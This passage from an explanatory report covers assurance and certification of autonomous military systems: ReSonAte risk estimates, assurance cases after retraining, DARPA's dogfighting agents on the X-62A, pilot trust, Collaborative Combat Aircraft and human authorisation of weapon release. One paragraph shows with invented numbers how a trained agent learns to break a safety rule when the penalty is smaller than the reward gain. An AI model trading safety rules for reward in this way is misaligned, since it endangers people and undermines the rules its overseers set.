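The calibration warrants some caution because the team took readings once a second, shuffled them, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the calibration set. Consecutive seconds of the same run tend to be alike, so the calibration readings were probably more familiar to the network than readings from a new mission would be. The vehicle also treats the thrusters as healthy whenever a diagnosis is rejected. That is reasonable if a better reading arrives a second later, but if every reading is unfamiliar, the vehicle may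 never respond to the damage.

The vehicle handles unfamiliar sonar images more cautiously. As the images become less familiar, it first slows to its minimum forward speed and then stops estimating the pipe's position. It resumes when the images look familiar again. A familiar-looking image can still mislead it, since an old pipe beside the right one might match the training data perfectly.

### An assurance case that changes at sea

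If a thruster fails during a mission, a vehicle that was acceptably safe can become too dangerous to keep operating. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes software that estimates the risk during the mission and updates the assurance case to match. DARPA's programme helped to fund the work.

ReSonAte uses bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat could lead to an accident and what might prevent it. Engineers call these preventive measures barriers. For the BlueROV2, the threat is an obstacle less than 30 metres away. If the vehicle fails to avoid it and comes within 5 metres, the diagram's central event, a loss of control over the hazard, has occurred. A last-moment manoeuvre is a further barrier that might still prevent a collision.

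If threats occur at a rate *T*, and two barriers fail with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the collision rate is *T* × *q*₁ × *q*₂. In an invented example, the vehicle meets two obstacles an hour, fails to avoid 5% of them in good time, and then fails in 20% of its last-moment manoeuvres. It would have 0.02 collisions an hour, or one every 50 hours. If a damaged thruster raised the failure probabilities to 15% and 50%, the rate would be 0.15 an hour, or about one collision every seven hours.

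Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently once ReSonAte has accounted for the known conditions. If silt on the sonar defeated both barriers at once and no monitor detected it, the collision rate in the first example would be 0.1 an hour, five times the software's estimate of 0.02.

Hartsell and colleagues used 350 simulations to estimate the probabilities for the underwater vehicle. In the run they describe, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle adjusted its thrusters. These are preliminary estimates rather than observed collision rates, and they had yet to be validated over more runs.

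Tests on a simulated car provide better evidence. Across 608 drives in varied and often deliberately bad conditions, ReSonAte's changing estimates fitted the collisions much better than a single average rate, even though the researchers had calculated that average from the same collisions. The software tended to overestimate the danger when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds. During the added delay, an underwater vehicle moving at one metre per second would travel 20 centimetres, which is usually tolerable, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel nearly six metres.

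If the estimated risk exceeds a set limit, ReSonAte can mark the relevant claim in the assurance case as invalid. The vehicle can then carry out a prepared response, such as surfacing. The published assurance case for the BlueROV2 combines ReSonAte with a standard argument that engineers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). Other researchers in DARPA's programme focused on individual learned components. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty.

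### What retraining does to the case

Stojcsics and colleagues train the BlueROV2's networks before a mission, and the networks do not learn during it, despite the programme's stated interest in systems that learn while operating. The vehicle adapts to a broken thruster by choosing a response that engineers prepared.

The assurance case below is hypothetical. Its top claim adapts wording from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who work in or with the Pentagon's AI office. Suppose the network that finds the pipe performs badly over gravel, so engineers retrain it and change nothing else.

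| Claim | Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: in currents up to 0.5 m/s, the vehicle inspects the pipe without unacceptable risk | The claims below | Uncertain |
| Engineers have identified the main hazards | Hazard analysis and bow-tie diagrams | Valid, if the vehicle's task is unchanged |
| The network finds the pipe | Results on 2,000 unseen sonar pictures | Invalid |
| Small sonar errors cannot hide the pipe | A proof about the network, for selected pictures | Invalid |
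| The monitor recognises unfamiliar pictures | Calibration against the old training data | Invalid |
| The vehicle turns away from obstacles ahead | Tests of separate, hand-written software | Valid |
| The collision risk stays below the limit | Simulations of the complete vehicle | Uncertain |
| The vehicle surfaces when its battery is low | Code review and tank tests | Valid |

The test results and the proof become invalid because they describe a network that the vehicle no longer uses. The new network may well be better, but nobody has shown that yet. The simulations are harder to judge because the obstacle-avoidance software has not changed, but the vehicle may meet more obstacles if the new network makes it turn more often.

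Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a process for such updates. Each claim is linked to its evidence and to an estimate of the work needed to replace that evidence. After a change, the process classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Computers can rerun the proofs that take little work to repeat, while people review the most important claims. For the underwater vehicle, engineers could repeat the proof and the picture tests overnight and send the vehicle to sea only if both succeeded.

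The process could save a lot of work, but it relies on complete links. If nobody had linked the collision simulations to the pipe-finding network, the software would wrongly leave that claim marked as valid. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, which updates an assurance argument when certain proofs or requirements change. They illustrate it with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The parts for monitoring the robot in operation and managing later changes are still only proposed.

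Kapusta and colleagues also want systems revalidated after updates, at regular intervals, or when conditions change. Regular revalidation matters even without a software update because the seabed can change, and a network that worked well over a new pipe may struggle once seaweed has covered it.

### What the vehicle must never do

Reachability analysis is well suited to negative requirements, which Fasano and Silva want defence programmes to treat as formally as any others. A rule might forbid the underwater vehicle from ever entering a zone around a wellhead. If the calculated range of positions never touches the zone, the vehicle obeys the rule, as long as the model is right. This holds even if the calculation overestimates the range.

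This works less well for a positive requirement, such as reaching the end of the pipe. A range of possible positions that includes the end shows only that the vehicle might get there.

The rule about the wellhead can stay the same each time engineers retrain the network, but they must redo any proof that depends on the old network. Enforcing the rule in separate software, as Fasano and Silva propose and as the F-16's ground-collision system does, would keep the evidence for it valid. Engineers would still need to show that the vehicle can locate the wellhead, which is difficult without satellite navigation.

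Prohibitions can also conflict with safe responses. The BlueROV2 surfaces when its battery runs low, but another rule might forbid surfacing in a shipping lane. Engineers would have to decide which rule takes priority, or keep the vehicle out of the lane unless it has enough power to leave.

The nuclear robot must avoid known radiation hot spots, slow down when radiation passes one threshold, and halt at a higher one. Engineers can prove that it will always halt as required. But if it enters an unmapped hot spot, it will stop there, and somebody may have to retrieve it from the radiation. The proof does not show whether halting is the right response, because it establishes only that the robot meets its specification.

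### Why the aviation software standard fits badly

DO-178C, the civil standard used for Protector's flight-critical software, relies on tracing each requirement to code. This works when a programmer has written the behaviour into the code. A line that makes a vehicle surface when its battery falls below 20% has an obvious purpose, and a reviewer can compare it with the requirement.

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No one can trace the recognition of a pipe to a single weight, or write a separate requirement for each of a million weights. The training data determine much of what the network does, but DO-178C was not designed for assessing whether a set of sonar images is complete or representative.

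The standard's test-coverage requirement is also too easy for a network to meet, so full coverage provides very little reassurance. In the two-neuron example, testing *x* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.8 switches each neuron both on and off. Those two tests exercise every decision in the network but check its output for only two readings. A few sonar pictures could likewise exercise all of a large network's code, and the network could still fail over gravel. Coverage is useful for hand-written software because unexecuted code warns that something remains untested.

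EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States formed a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation that would add to the existing rules. The standard, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the data and the training process as well as the finished software. It was still a draft in 2025.

The first edition covers only offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a network on labelled examples and then freeze it. The BlueROV2's fault-diagnosing network was trained this way, but a standard for aircraft would not apply to it. The edition does not cover controllers that keep learning in service or those trained by trial and reward, both of which DARPA included in its programme.

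The limit is sensible for a first edition. Authorities can at least examine a frozen network and know that the same network is in service. But a developer whose controller learns during flight must either agree a special approach with the authority or freeze the controller and lose some of its ability to adapt.

### How many systems developers certify

Many autonomous systems have entered use without certification. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers in several industries, most commonly space. Of the 41 who answered the question about certification, 24% said their system had gone through it.

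The figure is older than the publication date suggests, because the researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the figure shows how developers treated mostly hand-written autonomy seven years ago. The 24% represents about ten systems, and even with a random sample the true share could have been between about 14% and 39%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited respondents through contacts, mailing lists and conferences.

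Respondents also used "certification" loosely. The standards they named were NASA's, a security guide and companies' internal rules. These may be demanding, but meeting them is not the same as holding a type certificate from an aviation authority. A low certification rate is not necessarily alarming, since a research robot in a fenced yard may not need a certificate. However, 45% of the respondents who rated their applications said a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

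More worryingly, only 56% of 32 respondents said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions. Automated analysis of models, the family of methods closest to DARPA's proofs, was the least common way of checking autonomous components during development. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey, which should show whether practice has changed as machine learning has spread.

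### DARPA's later programmes

The closest successor to Assured Autonomy is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR, which DARPA announced in 2022 with Neema as its manager. It combines neural networks with explicit rules and reasoning. On the underwater vehicle, for example, a network might label the pipe in each sonar picture, and a rule might reject any result in which the pipe jumped ten metres sideways. Engineers can read and check such a rule, but it would reject a correct result if the pipe had broken and shifted.

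DARPA began Learning Introspective Control (LINC) while Assured Autonomy was still running. LINC addresses machines that must change how they steer after damage or in unexpected conditions. This is closer to learning in service than the BlueROV2's prepared responses are, so it would be harder to certify.

A third programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), began in 2024 and looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. It covers AI in general rather than vehicles. If it succeeds, engineers may be able to predict how a retrained network will perform on gravel instead of relying on the next set of tests.

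## AI pilots: the X-62A tests, US collaborative combat aircraft and Australia's Ghost Bat

Another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), flew a full-size fighter using AI agents, programs that had learned in simulation which commands to give. The aircraft, the X-62A, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that software could make it handle like other types of aircraft. It first flew under the agents' control in December 2022.

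DARPA began ACE in 2019 to build trust in combat autonomy. It chose dogfighting, close-range combat in which each pilot tries to get behind the other, as the test problem. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said ACE's results had contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly beside American fighters.

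### Training an agent to dogfight

The agents learned by trial and reward in a simulator, without being shown the right manoeuvres. DARPA tested the idea in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a knockout competition in which agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against each other. The trials were meant to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres at all (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot, with both flying in a simulator.

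*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one team built its agent. The team trained several policies, which are neural networks that turn the current situation into a command. Each specialised in one part of a fight, and another policy chose between them as the fight changed. The team used curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. The finalists also practised against one another's agents, expert human pilots and opponents supplied by DARPA, some of which flew like cruise missiles.

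A common way to teach such an agent safety rules is to deduct points for breaking them, but a penalty doesn't rule out violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent earns 1 point for a win and loses 0.05 for passing within 500 feet of the opponent. If a close pass raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.1 points on average, which is more than the penalty, so training will teach the agent to break the rule. A penalty of 0.5 would outweigh that gain. Even then, the agent learns only from the situations it meets in training.

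### From the simulator to the aircraft

The ACE teams first ran each agent in a software-only simulation, then connected it to real aircraft hardware while a computer simulated the flight, and finally flew it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot of uncrewed aircraft, calls this build-up rigorous.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote a software framework that let AI agents from different developers control the X-62A. In December 2022, the laboratory and three companies each flew their own algorithms on it against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the teams skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. They had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations,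 which the programme manager had expected.

A safety pilot on board could disengage the agent at any time by means independent of it. The teams also trained and tested the agents to stay within the aircraft's flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules, such as firing only where the path to the target is clear. The Pentagon's programme update said this work came "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Nobody could yet prove that the agents would comply, so the teams relied on training, testing and the safety pilot.

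Engineers kept changing the software between test flights, which ran from December 2022 to September 2023. The Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose flying. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision, which left the safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

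### What 21 flights can show

The safety pilots did not have to disengage the agent during any of the dogfights. Even if they had not had to do so on any of the 21 flights, the 3/*n* rule would support only the claim that a pilot has to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven.

The rule also holds only if the software stays the same, but engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights are therefore better evidence of how the teams changed and rechecked software than of how any one agent performs. The line count is also a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without any change to the code.

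This is still a considerable result because, according to Kohler, the Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning in such systems, citing the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A let testers try an unproven agent at full speed and survive its errors. Flights like these are also one way to develop the test procedures that the Pentagon still lacks for reinforcement learning.

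Officials did not tell DefenseScoop who won the 2023 dogfights. Kendall had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed its advantage to speed, saying that a very good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react and the AI takes a microsecond. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels 75 metres in three tenths of a second, which can matter a good deal in a close fight. But the control surfaces and the aircraft still take time to respond, so the agent's advantage is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

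Winning dogfights would not show that an agent behaves soundly in combat. According to the test pilot's paper, the X-62A's fights had not, as of May 2025, involved real sensors, contested conditions, uncooperative opponents or any mission except air combat. An agent that receives every aircraft's position as data may keep its line of fire clear, but that does not show it can recognise an airliner from a faint infrared signal or hold fire when it is unsure. Better missiles and sensors have also gradually made fighting beyond visual range, rather than dogfighting, the main type of air combat, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

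The Air Force has begun to address the lack of real sensors. DefenseScoop reports that the X-62A later made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes an upgrade that will let agents combine several kinds of operational sensor.

Unexpected conditions are harder to test. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) analyses an earlier Navy case, the flight tests of a helicopter that chose its own landing spot. The helicopter could complete the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. Costello points out that the Navy certifies an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will be responsible for it, and that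 a commanding officer qualifies pilots largely by trusting their decisions when things go wrong. There is no equivalent way to qualify an AI pilot.

Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, argued that dogfighting was only a starting point and that every lesson applies to any task given to an autonomous system. That is reasonable for lessons about test methods, such as how to build up to a risky manoeuvre, but an agent's good behaviour in one task is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in another.

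### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

ACE also studied the pilot who would sit in the cockpit while an agent flew. DARPA plans for that pilot to manage the wider battle, which she can do only if she is willing to stop watching the agent for a while.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine combat scenarios in live flight. An autonomous agent controlled each pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a mission-management task. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and calculated their mental workload during the flights. They identified three possible signs of trust: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload. They validated these signs against the pilots' own ratings.

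Each sign is ambiguous. A pilot may disengage a competent agent because she dislikes its style, as the test pilots of the optionally piloted aircraft did when it taxied too slowly. Frequent glances may mean distrust or just good habits. Combining the measures helps, and measuring trust during a flight avoids relying on pilots' memories afterwards. But Highland and colleagues did not sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which they left to later work.

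Judging whether a pilot trusts an AI agent appropriately requires knowing how good the agent is. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Glenn Taylor, 2022) sets out a test that compares three probabilities of success: the pilot's own (*P*_man), the agent's (*P*_auto), and the pilot's estimate of the agent's (*P*_trust).

- Overtrust: *P*_trust > *P*_man > *P*_auto
- Undertrust: *P*_trust < *P*_man < *P*_auto

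Suppose a pilot would win 70% of fights and the agent would win 60%, but the pilot believes the agent would win 80%. She overtrusts the agent, because she will hand over control when she should keep it. If the agent would win 75% and she believed it would win 95%, the test would not detect her overestimate, because handing over would still be the right decision. She might nevertheless look away for far too long. That error would show up under Lee and See's idea of calibration, which compares trust with capability directly.

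Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reported that Taylor's company, SoarTech, led the first phase of the trust research. SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit with cues about the agent. One cue showed whether the agent assessed the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found it useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate would supply *P*_auto, but it was hard to compute and would be useless if unreliable. A third cue warned of hard turns but did not fully work in time for the evaluation. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so designers had to slow the display to a rate people could follow.

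Taylor adds that a calibrated display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less. The latest published experiment, reported in Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), added a system that helped pilots divide their attention during live combat manoeuvres. Pilots did better at their other tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The better performance and lower workload are clear benefits, but the extra trust was a benefit only if the autonomy deserved it, and the researchers only simulated an agent being in control. Schnell also helped to run the 2022 experiment, so the two results come from closely connected teams.

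DARPA held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A later that year. No results from those flights appear to be public, so it is unclear how pilots' trust compares with the abilities of the agents that fought the F-16.

### Buying the aircraft and its tactics separately

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force ordered its first production Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. The prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, had first flown in August and October 2025. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the service expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. In September the Air Force set a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft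 by 2032* (2026) on the investors' site Primary Ignition.

The Air Force is buying the tactical software separately from the aircraft. 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) quotes the service describing this as the decoupling of hardware from software. The service put six companies in a six-year pool and chose Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to start work. These three will compete in two six-month rounds, and the service plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews a useful combat capability.

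Each aircraft therefore has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps it flying, and mission autonomy controls its tactics. The mission software might request a turn towards a point, and the flight software would calculate how to move the control surfaces. The Air Force and its partners wrote a standard for connecting the two layers, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which defines interfaces and supplies reference code. Aircraft manufacturers must integrate software that complies with it.

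In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had validated the architecture on both prototypes. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, Collins' software had by then exchanged data with the YFQ-42A's mission systems and commanded the aircraft in flight. Shield AI's software was on the YFQ-44A and in system tests, but had not yet been demonstrated in flight.

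This showed that two companies could connect their software to two different aircraft through one standard, which is a real achievement. The Air Force went further and called it proof that software could move between suppliers and aircraft. Two programs and two aircraft make four possible pairings, but this account covers only two of them, and only one of those in flight. A stronger test would move Collins' software to the YFQ-44A and compare how long the work took and how the aircraft behaved. Shield AI's program has flown on other aircraft, including the X-62A and a helicopter, though those moves may not have depended on the architecture.

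### Can the tactics change without recertifying the aircraft?

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the approach would let the service deploy the best algorithms "rapidly" on any compliant aircraft. That will be possible only if airworthiness officials do not have to re-examine the whole aircraft after every update. As in run-time assurance, if the flight software blocks unsafe commands, much of the airworthiness evidence should remain valid after a change of tactics.

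But the evidence also rests on assumptions about how the aircraft will fly, and new tactics can break these without sending a single faulty command:

| New tactic | Assumption it could break | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Fire weapons in a different order | The aircraft's weight and balance | Handling with each remaining load |
| Turn harder and more often | The rate at which the structure wears out | Fatigue tests and inspection intervals |
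| Release a missile in a steep turn | The conditions for a clean release | Separation tests |
| Process more sensor data | The power and cooling left for flight computers | Tests under full load |
| Fly closer to crewed fighters | Who is in danger if control fails | Collision risk |

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. The journalist Matt Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype.

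A fault in the flight software caused the crash, not bad tactics. But the crash shows how much the autopilot depends on correct information about the aircraft's load, and mission software could change that load by choosing what to fire. Suppose a 3,000-kilogram aircraft carries a 150-kilogram missile one metre ahead of its centre of gravity. Firing the missile moves the centre of gravity back by 150/2,850 of a metre, or about five centimetres. Engineers can easily allow for a shift they know about. But if they tested the aircraft firing its missiles in only one order, a program that fires them in another order may create a balance that has not been tested in flight.

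Structural wear would take longer to appear. In many metal parts, fatigue damage rises steeply with load. If it rises with the fourth power of load, a turn that loads the wing 20% more heavily causes about twice the damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The wing would then wear out in about half the expected number of flights, even if every turn stayed within the certified limit.

A safety limit can also prevent a manoeuvre that the mission software has planned. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft that accelerates sideways at 6 g turns with a radius of about 1,060 metres. If the flight software allows only 4 g because of the load under the wing, the radius grows to about 1,590 metres. An aircraft that would have passed behind another in the tighter turn might now be heading for it. Each layer would have worked as specified, so engineers need to test the layers together.

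The claim is therefore plausible for a limited class of changes. A new rule for deciding which of two targets to approach first, for example, should not require engineers to reassess the wing. If a change affects loads, speeds, spacing or weapons, someone has to check the old assumptions, and the flight software should enforce as many of them as it can. An interface test like February's does not show that those assumptions hold.

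Frequent updates would also affect the pilots who command these aircraft. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a small experiment in which fighter pilots supervised four simulated drones. When one was unreliable, the pilots did not lose trust in the others. That seems sensible if the drones run different software, but it may be a mistake if all four have just received the same update, because one drone's failure is then good evidence that the others are unreliable too.

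### A Navy test that borrowed a NASA aircraft

If the tactical software keeps changing, the parts that enforce limits have to be very well tested. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026) propose a cheaper way to do this in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*. Two of them work for the US Navy's aviation organisations, but the paper, published in a testing journal in March 2026, is their own argument, not Navy policy.

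Agte and colleagues are concerned that managers of weapons programmes avoid new technology. If a missile's whole test plan depends on an unproven safety unit and the unit fails, the programme stops and costs rise, so managers tend to pick an old unit that performs worse. Agte and colleagues want engineers to test the new unit separately, on a borrowed aircraft, before any programme depends on it. If it fails there, the engineers can redesign it and fly it again without delaying anyone.

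They tried this with an autonomous flight termination system, which destroys a missile that strays from its test range. Traditionally, a person on the ground sends the destruct command by radio, which requires equipment within radio range of the missile. The new unit triggers destruction itself, based on a comparison of its satellite-derived position with stored boundaries. It follows hand-written rules and does not learn.

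On 13 September 2025 the team flew the unit on a crewed NASA aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base, and the crew deliberately crossed invisible boundaries. The unit issued its termination command after the crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation. It also disabled itself correctly when it passed a programmed "gate". The radio link captured more than 99.99% of the data. Agte and colleagues put the cost at less than half that of similar tests using traditional methods.

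The test is good evidence that the unit's logic works on real hardware in flight, but weaker evidence that it would work on a missile. If the unit checked its position ten times a second, an aircraft at 150 metres a second would travel 15 metres between checks, while a missile at 1,000 metres a second would travel 100. A missile would also shake the unit harder and accelerate faster. Agte and colleagues concede that the mounting differed, but argue that the unit handled the same data flows.

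Deliberately crossing boundaries shows that the unit detects a straying missile, but engineers need separate evidence that it rarely destroys one that is on course, just as the F-16's collision-avoidance system needed separate evidence on false alarms. Gathering that evidence takes many uneventful flight hours, which a borrowed aircraft could supply fairly cheaply.

Agte and colleagues mention the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as examples of systems that will raise the same questions about safe interaction. Their method would suit parts of those aircraft that have a narrow job and written rules, such as a unit that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. It would be less useful for mission autonomy, where the difficulty is specifying good behaviour. The "trust" in their title includes that of the manager who decides what to buy. A successful flight could persuade that manager without helping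 a pilot judge when to rely on the finished aircraft.

### Who authorises the shot

Both American prototypes have fired a missile. On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Primary Ignition reports that Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the launch. The Air Force had been flying the aircraft with an inert missile attached since February to prepare. At the start of December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A had launched the same type of missile from its internal bay.

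Both aircraft fired at targets that existed only as data. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the data and the human's permission reach the right place, but not whether the aircraft would find a real target or whether the operator would recognise a wrong one.

Australia's Ghost Bat, or MQ-28, an uncrewed jet that Boeing Defence Australia developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, had already undergone a more realistic test. In December 2025 it destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. Ekonomim's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat ilk hava-hava füze testini başarıyla tamamladı* reports that an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took control after take-off, an F/A-18F fighter found the target and shared its position, and Ghost Bat then moved into place, received permission and fired.

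This arrangement gave people more information than the Patriot crews had in 2003, because a crewed fighter had found the target and a radar aircraft was part of the team. But everyone at Woomera knew the target was a drone, so the trial did not test whether the team would have held fire against a friendly aircraft.

Boeing then took Ghost Bat abroad. In May 2026 the company reported that the aircraft had made three flights from Point Mugu in California. Ghost Bat then joined the multinational exercise Valiant Shield from 22 June to 1 July, the first collaborative combat aircraft to do so, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

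At the start of December 2026 Boeing announced that Ghost Bat had dropped a bomb on a ground target for the first time, again from Point Mugu. The aircraft took off and positioned itself autonomously, and an operator in a ground station authorised the release. Boeing did not give the test date or say whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*, which relays Defense News. Portal Obronny's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat z nową, zabójczą zdolnością* identifies the operator as Boeing's own. This is normal in a company trial, but it means the test shows little about how a busy air force crew would decide. The bomb is also designed for fixed targets, so the operator did not have to deal with a moving target or passing civilian traffic.

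None of these trials replaces an airworthiness approval, which in Australia is the responsibility of the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, the military regulator. The trials took place over Woomera, which is almost empty, and over the sea at Point Mugu, so they do not show that Ghost Bat could meet the standard Britain required before Protector could fly over towns. Boeing also plans a version with a larger wing that would carry more fuel and weapons and would need new structural evidence.

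At long range, requiring a person to approve each shot is easier to reconcile with Kendall's warning that, with a human in the loop, "you will lose". If two aircraft are 60 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres a second, an operator who takes five seconds to approve a shot lets the gap shrink by 2.5 kilometres, which is a disadvantage but probably a tolerable one. In a dogfight, the chance to fire could last only five seconds. It therefore makes sense that software currently handles the manoeuvring, where tenths of a second count, while a person decides whether to fire.

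However, requiring permission to fire makes the aircraft dependent on its radio link. Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026) lists a reliable chain of command under jamming among the main aims of current development. If an enemy jams the link, an aircraft that needs permission cannot fire. That protects friendly aircraft, as the Patriot's Weapon Safe control does, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to disarm a fleet, and commanders may be tempted to give permission before take-off.

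Portfolio also points out that if every uncrewed jet needs its own full-time supervisor, the work has only moved from the cockpit to the ground. In July 2026 an experimental Air Force unit took over the American prototypes at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to study how crews would run and maintain them. The number of aircraft one person can supervise is among the most useful things the unit could measure. It would need to count the bad requests to fire that the supervisor approves as well as the good ones, because a person watching eight aircraft may soon approve every request.

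## Uncrewed vessels: US Navy tests and Australia's patrol-boat trial

An uncrewed boat may stay at sea for days or weeks, while an uncrewed jet lands within hours. Controllers can clear other traffic out of the jet's way, but the boat may be among ferries and fishing boats whose crews do not know that it has nobody aboard. Its radio link may fail beyond the horizon. An underwater vehicle has almost no radio link because seawater absorbs radio waves.

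### Good seamanship, repairs and reaction time

Some of the international collision rules are easy to program. When two powered vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their courses cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way, and the other holds its course and speed.

Other rules depend on judgement. Mariners must act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and must take any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. They may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The rules set no distances or times for these duties, so an engineer has to choose them. A passing distance that suits a ferry may be much too small for a trawler towing a net.

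Faults are also harder to deal with. *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, by Horne, Grimley and colleagues (2024), notes that an autonomous vessel has nobody aboard to maintain it, repair defects or limit the damage after an accident. If, to use invented numbers, a vital pump fails once every 2,000 hours on average, the chance of a failure over a 30-day voyage is 1 − e^(−720/2,000), or about 30%. A crew that could repair nine failures in ten would cut the chance of losing the pump permanently to about 3.5%. Without a crew, a second pump would cut the chance of having no working pump to about 9%, provided that a shared cause, such as dirty fuel or a flooded compartment, did not disable both.

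A remote operator may also have too little time to prevent a collision. Two boats heading straight for each other at 30 knots close the distance between them at about 31 metres a second, so they cover a 300-metre gap in 9.7 seconds. Suppose whoever is steering one boat needs three seconds to recognise the danger and decide what to do, and the boat takes another second to start turning. If it then accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, it moves *t*² metres sideways in *t* seconds. The table assumes that the other boat keeps its course and speed.

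| Who steers | Total delay on the link | Time left for the turn | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmsman aboard | None | 5.7 s | 33 m |
| Remote operator | 2 s | 3.7 s | 14 m |
| Remote operator | 4 s | 1.7 s | 3 m |
| Remote operator | 6 s | None | None |

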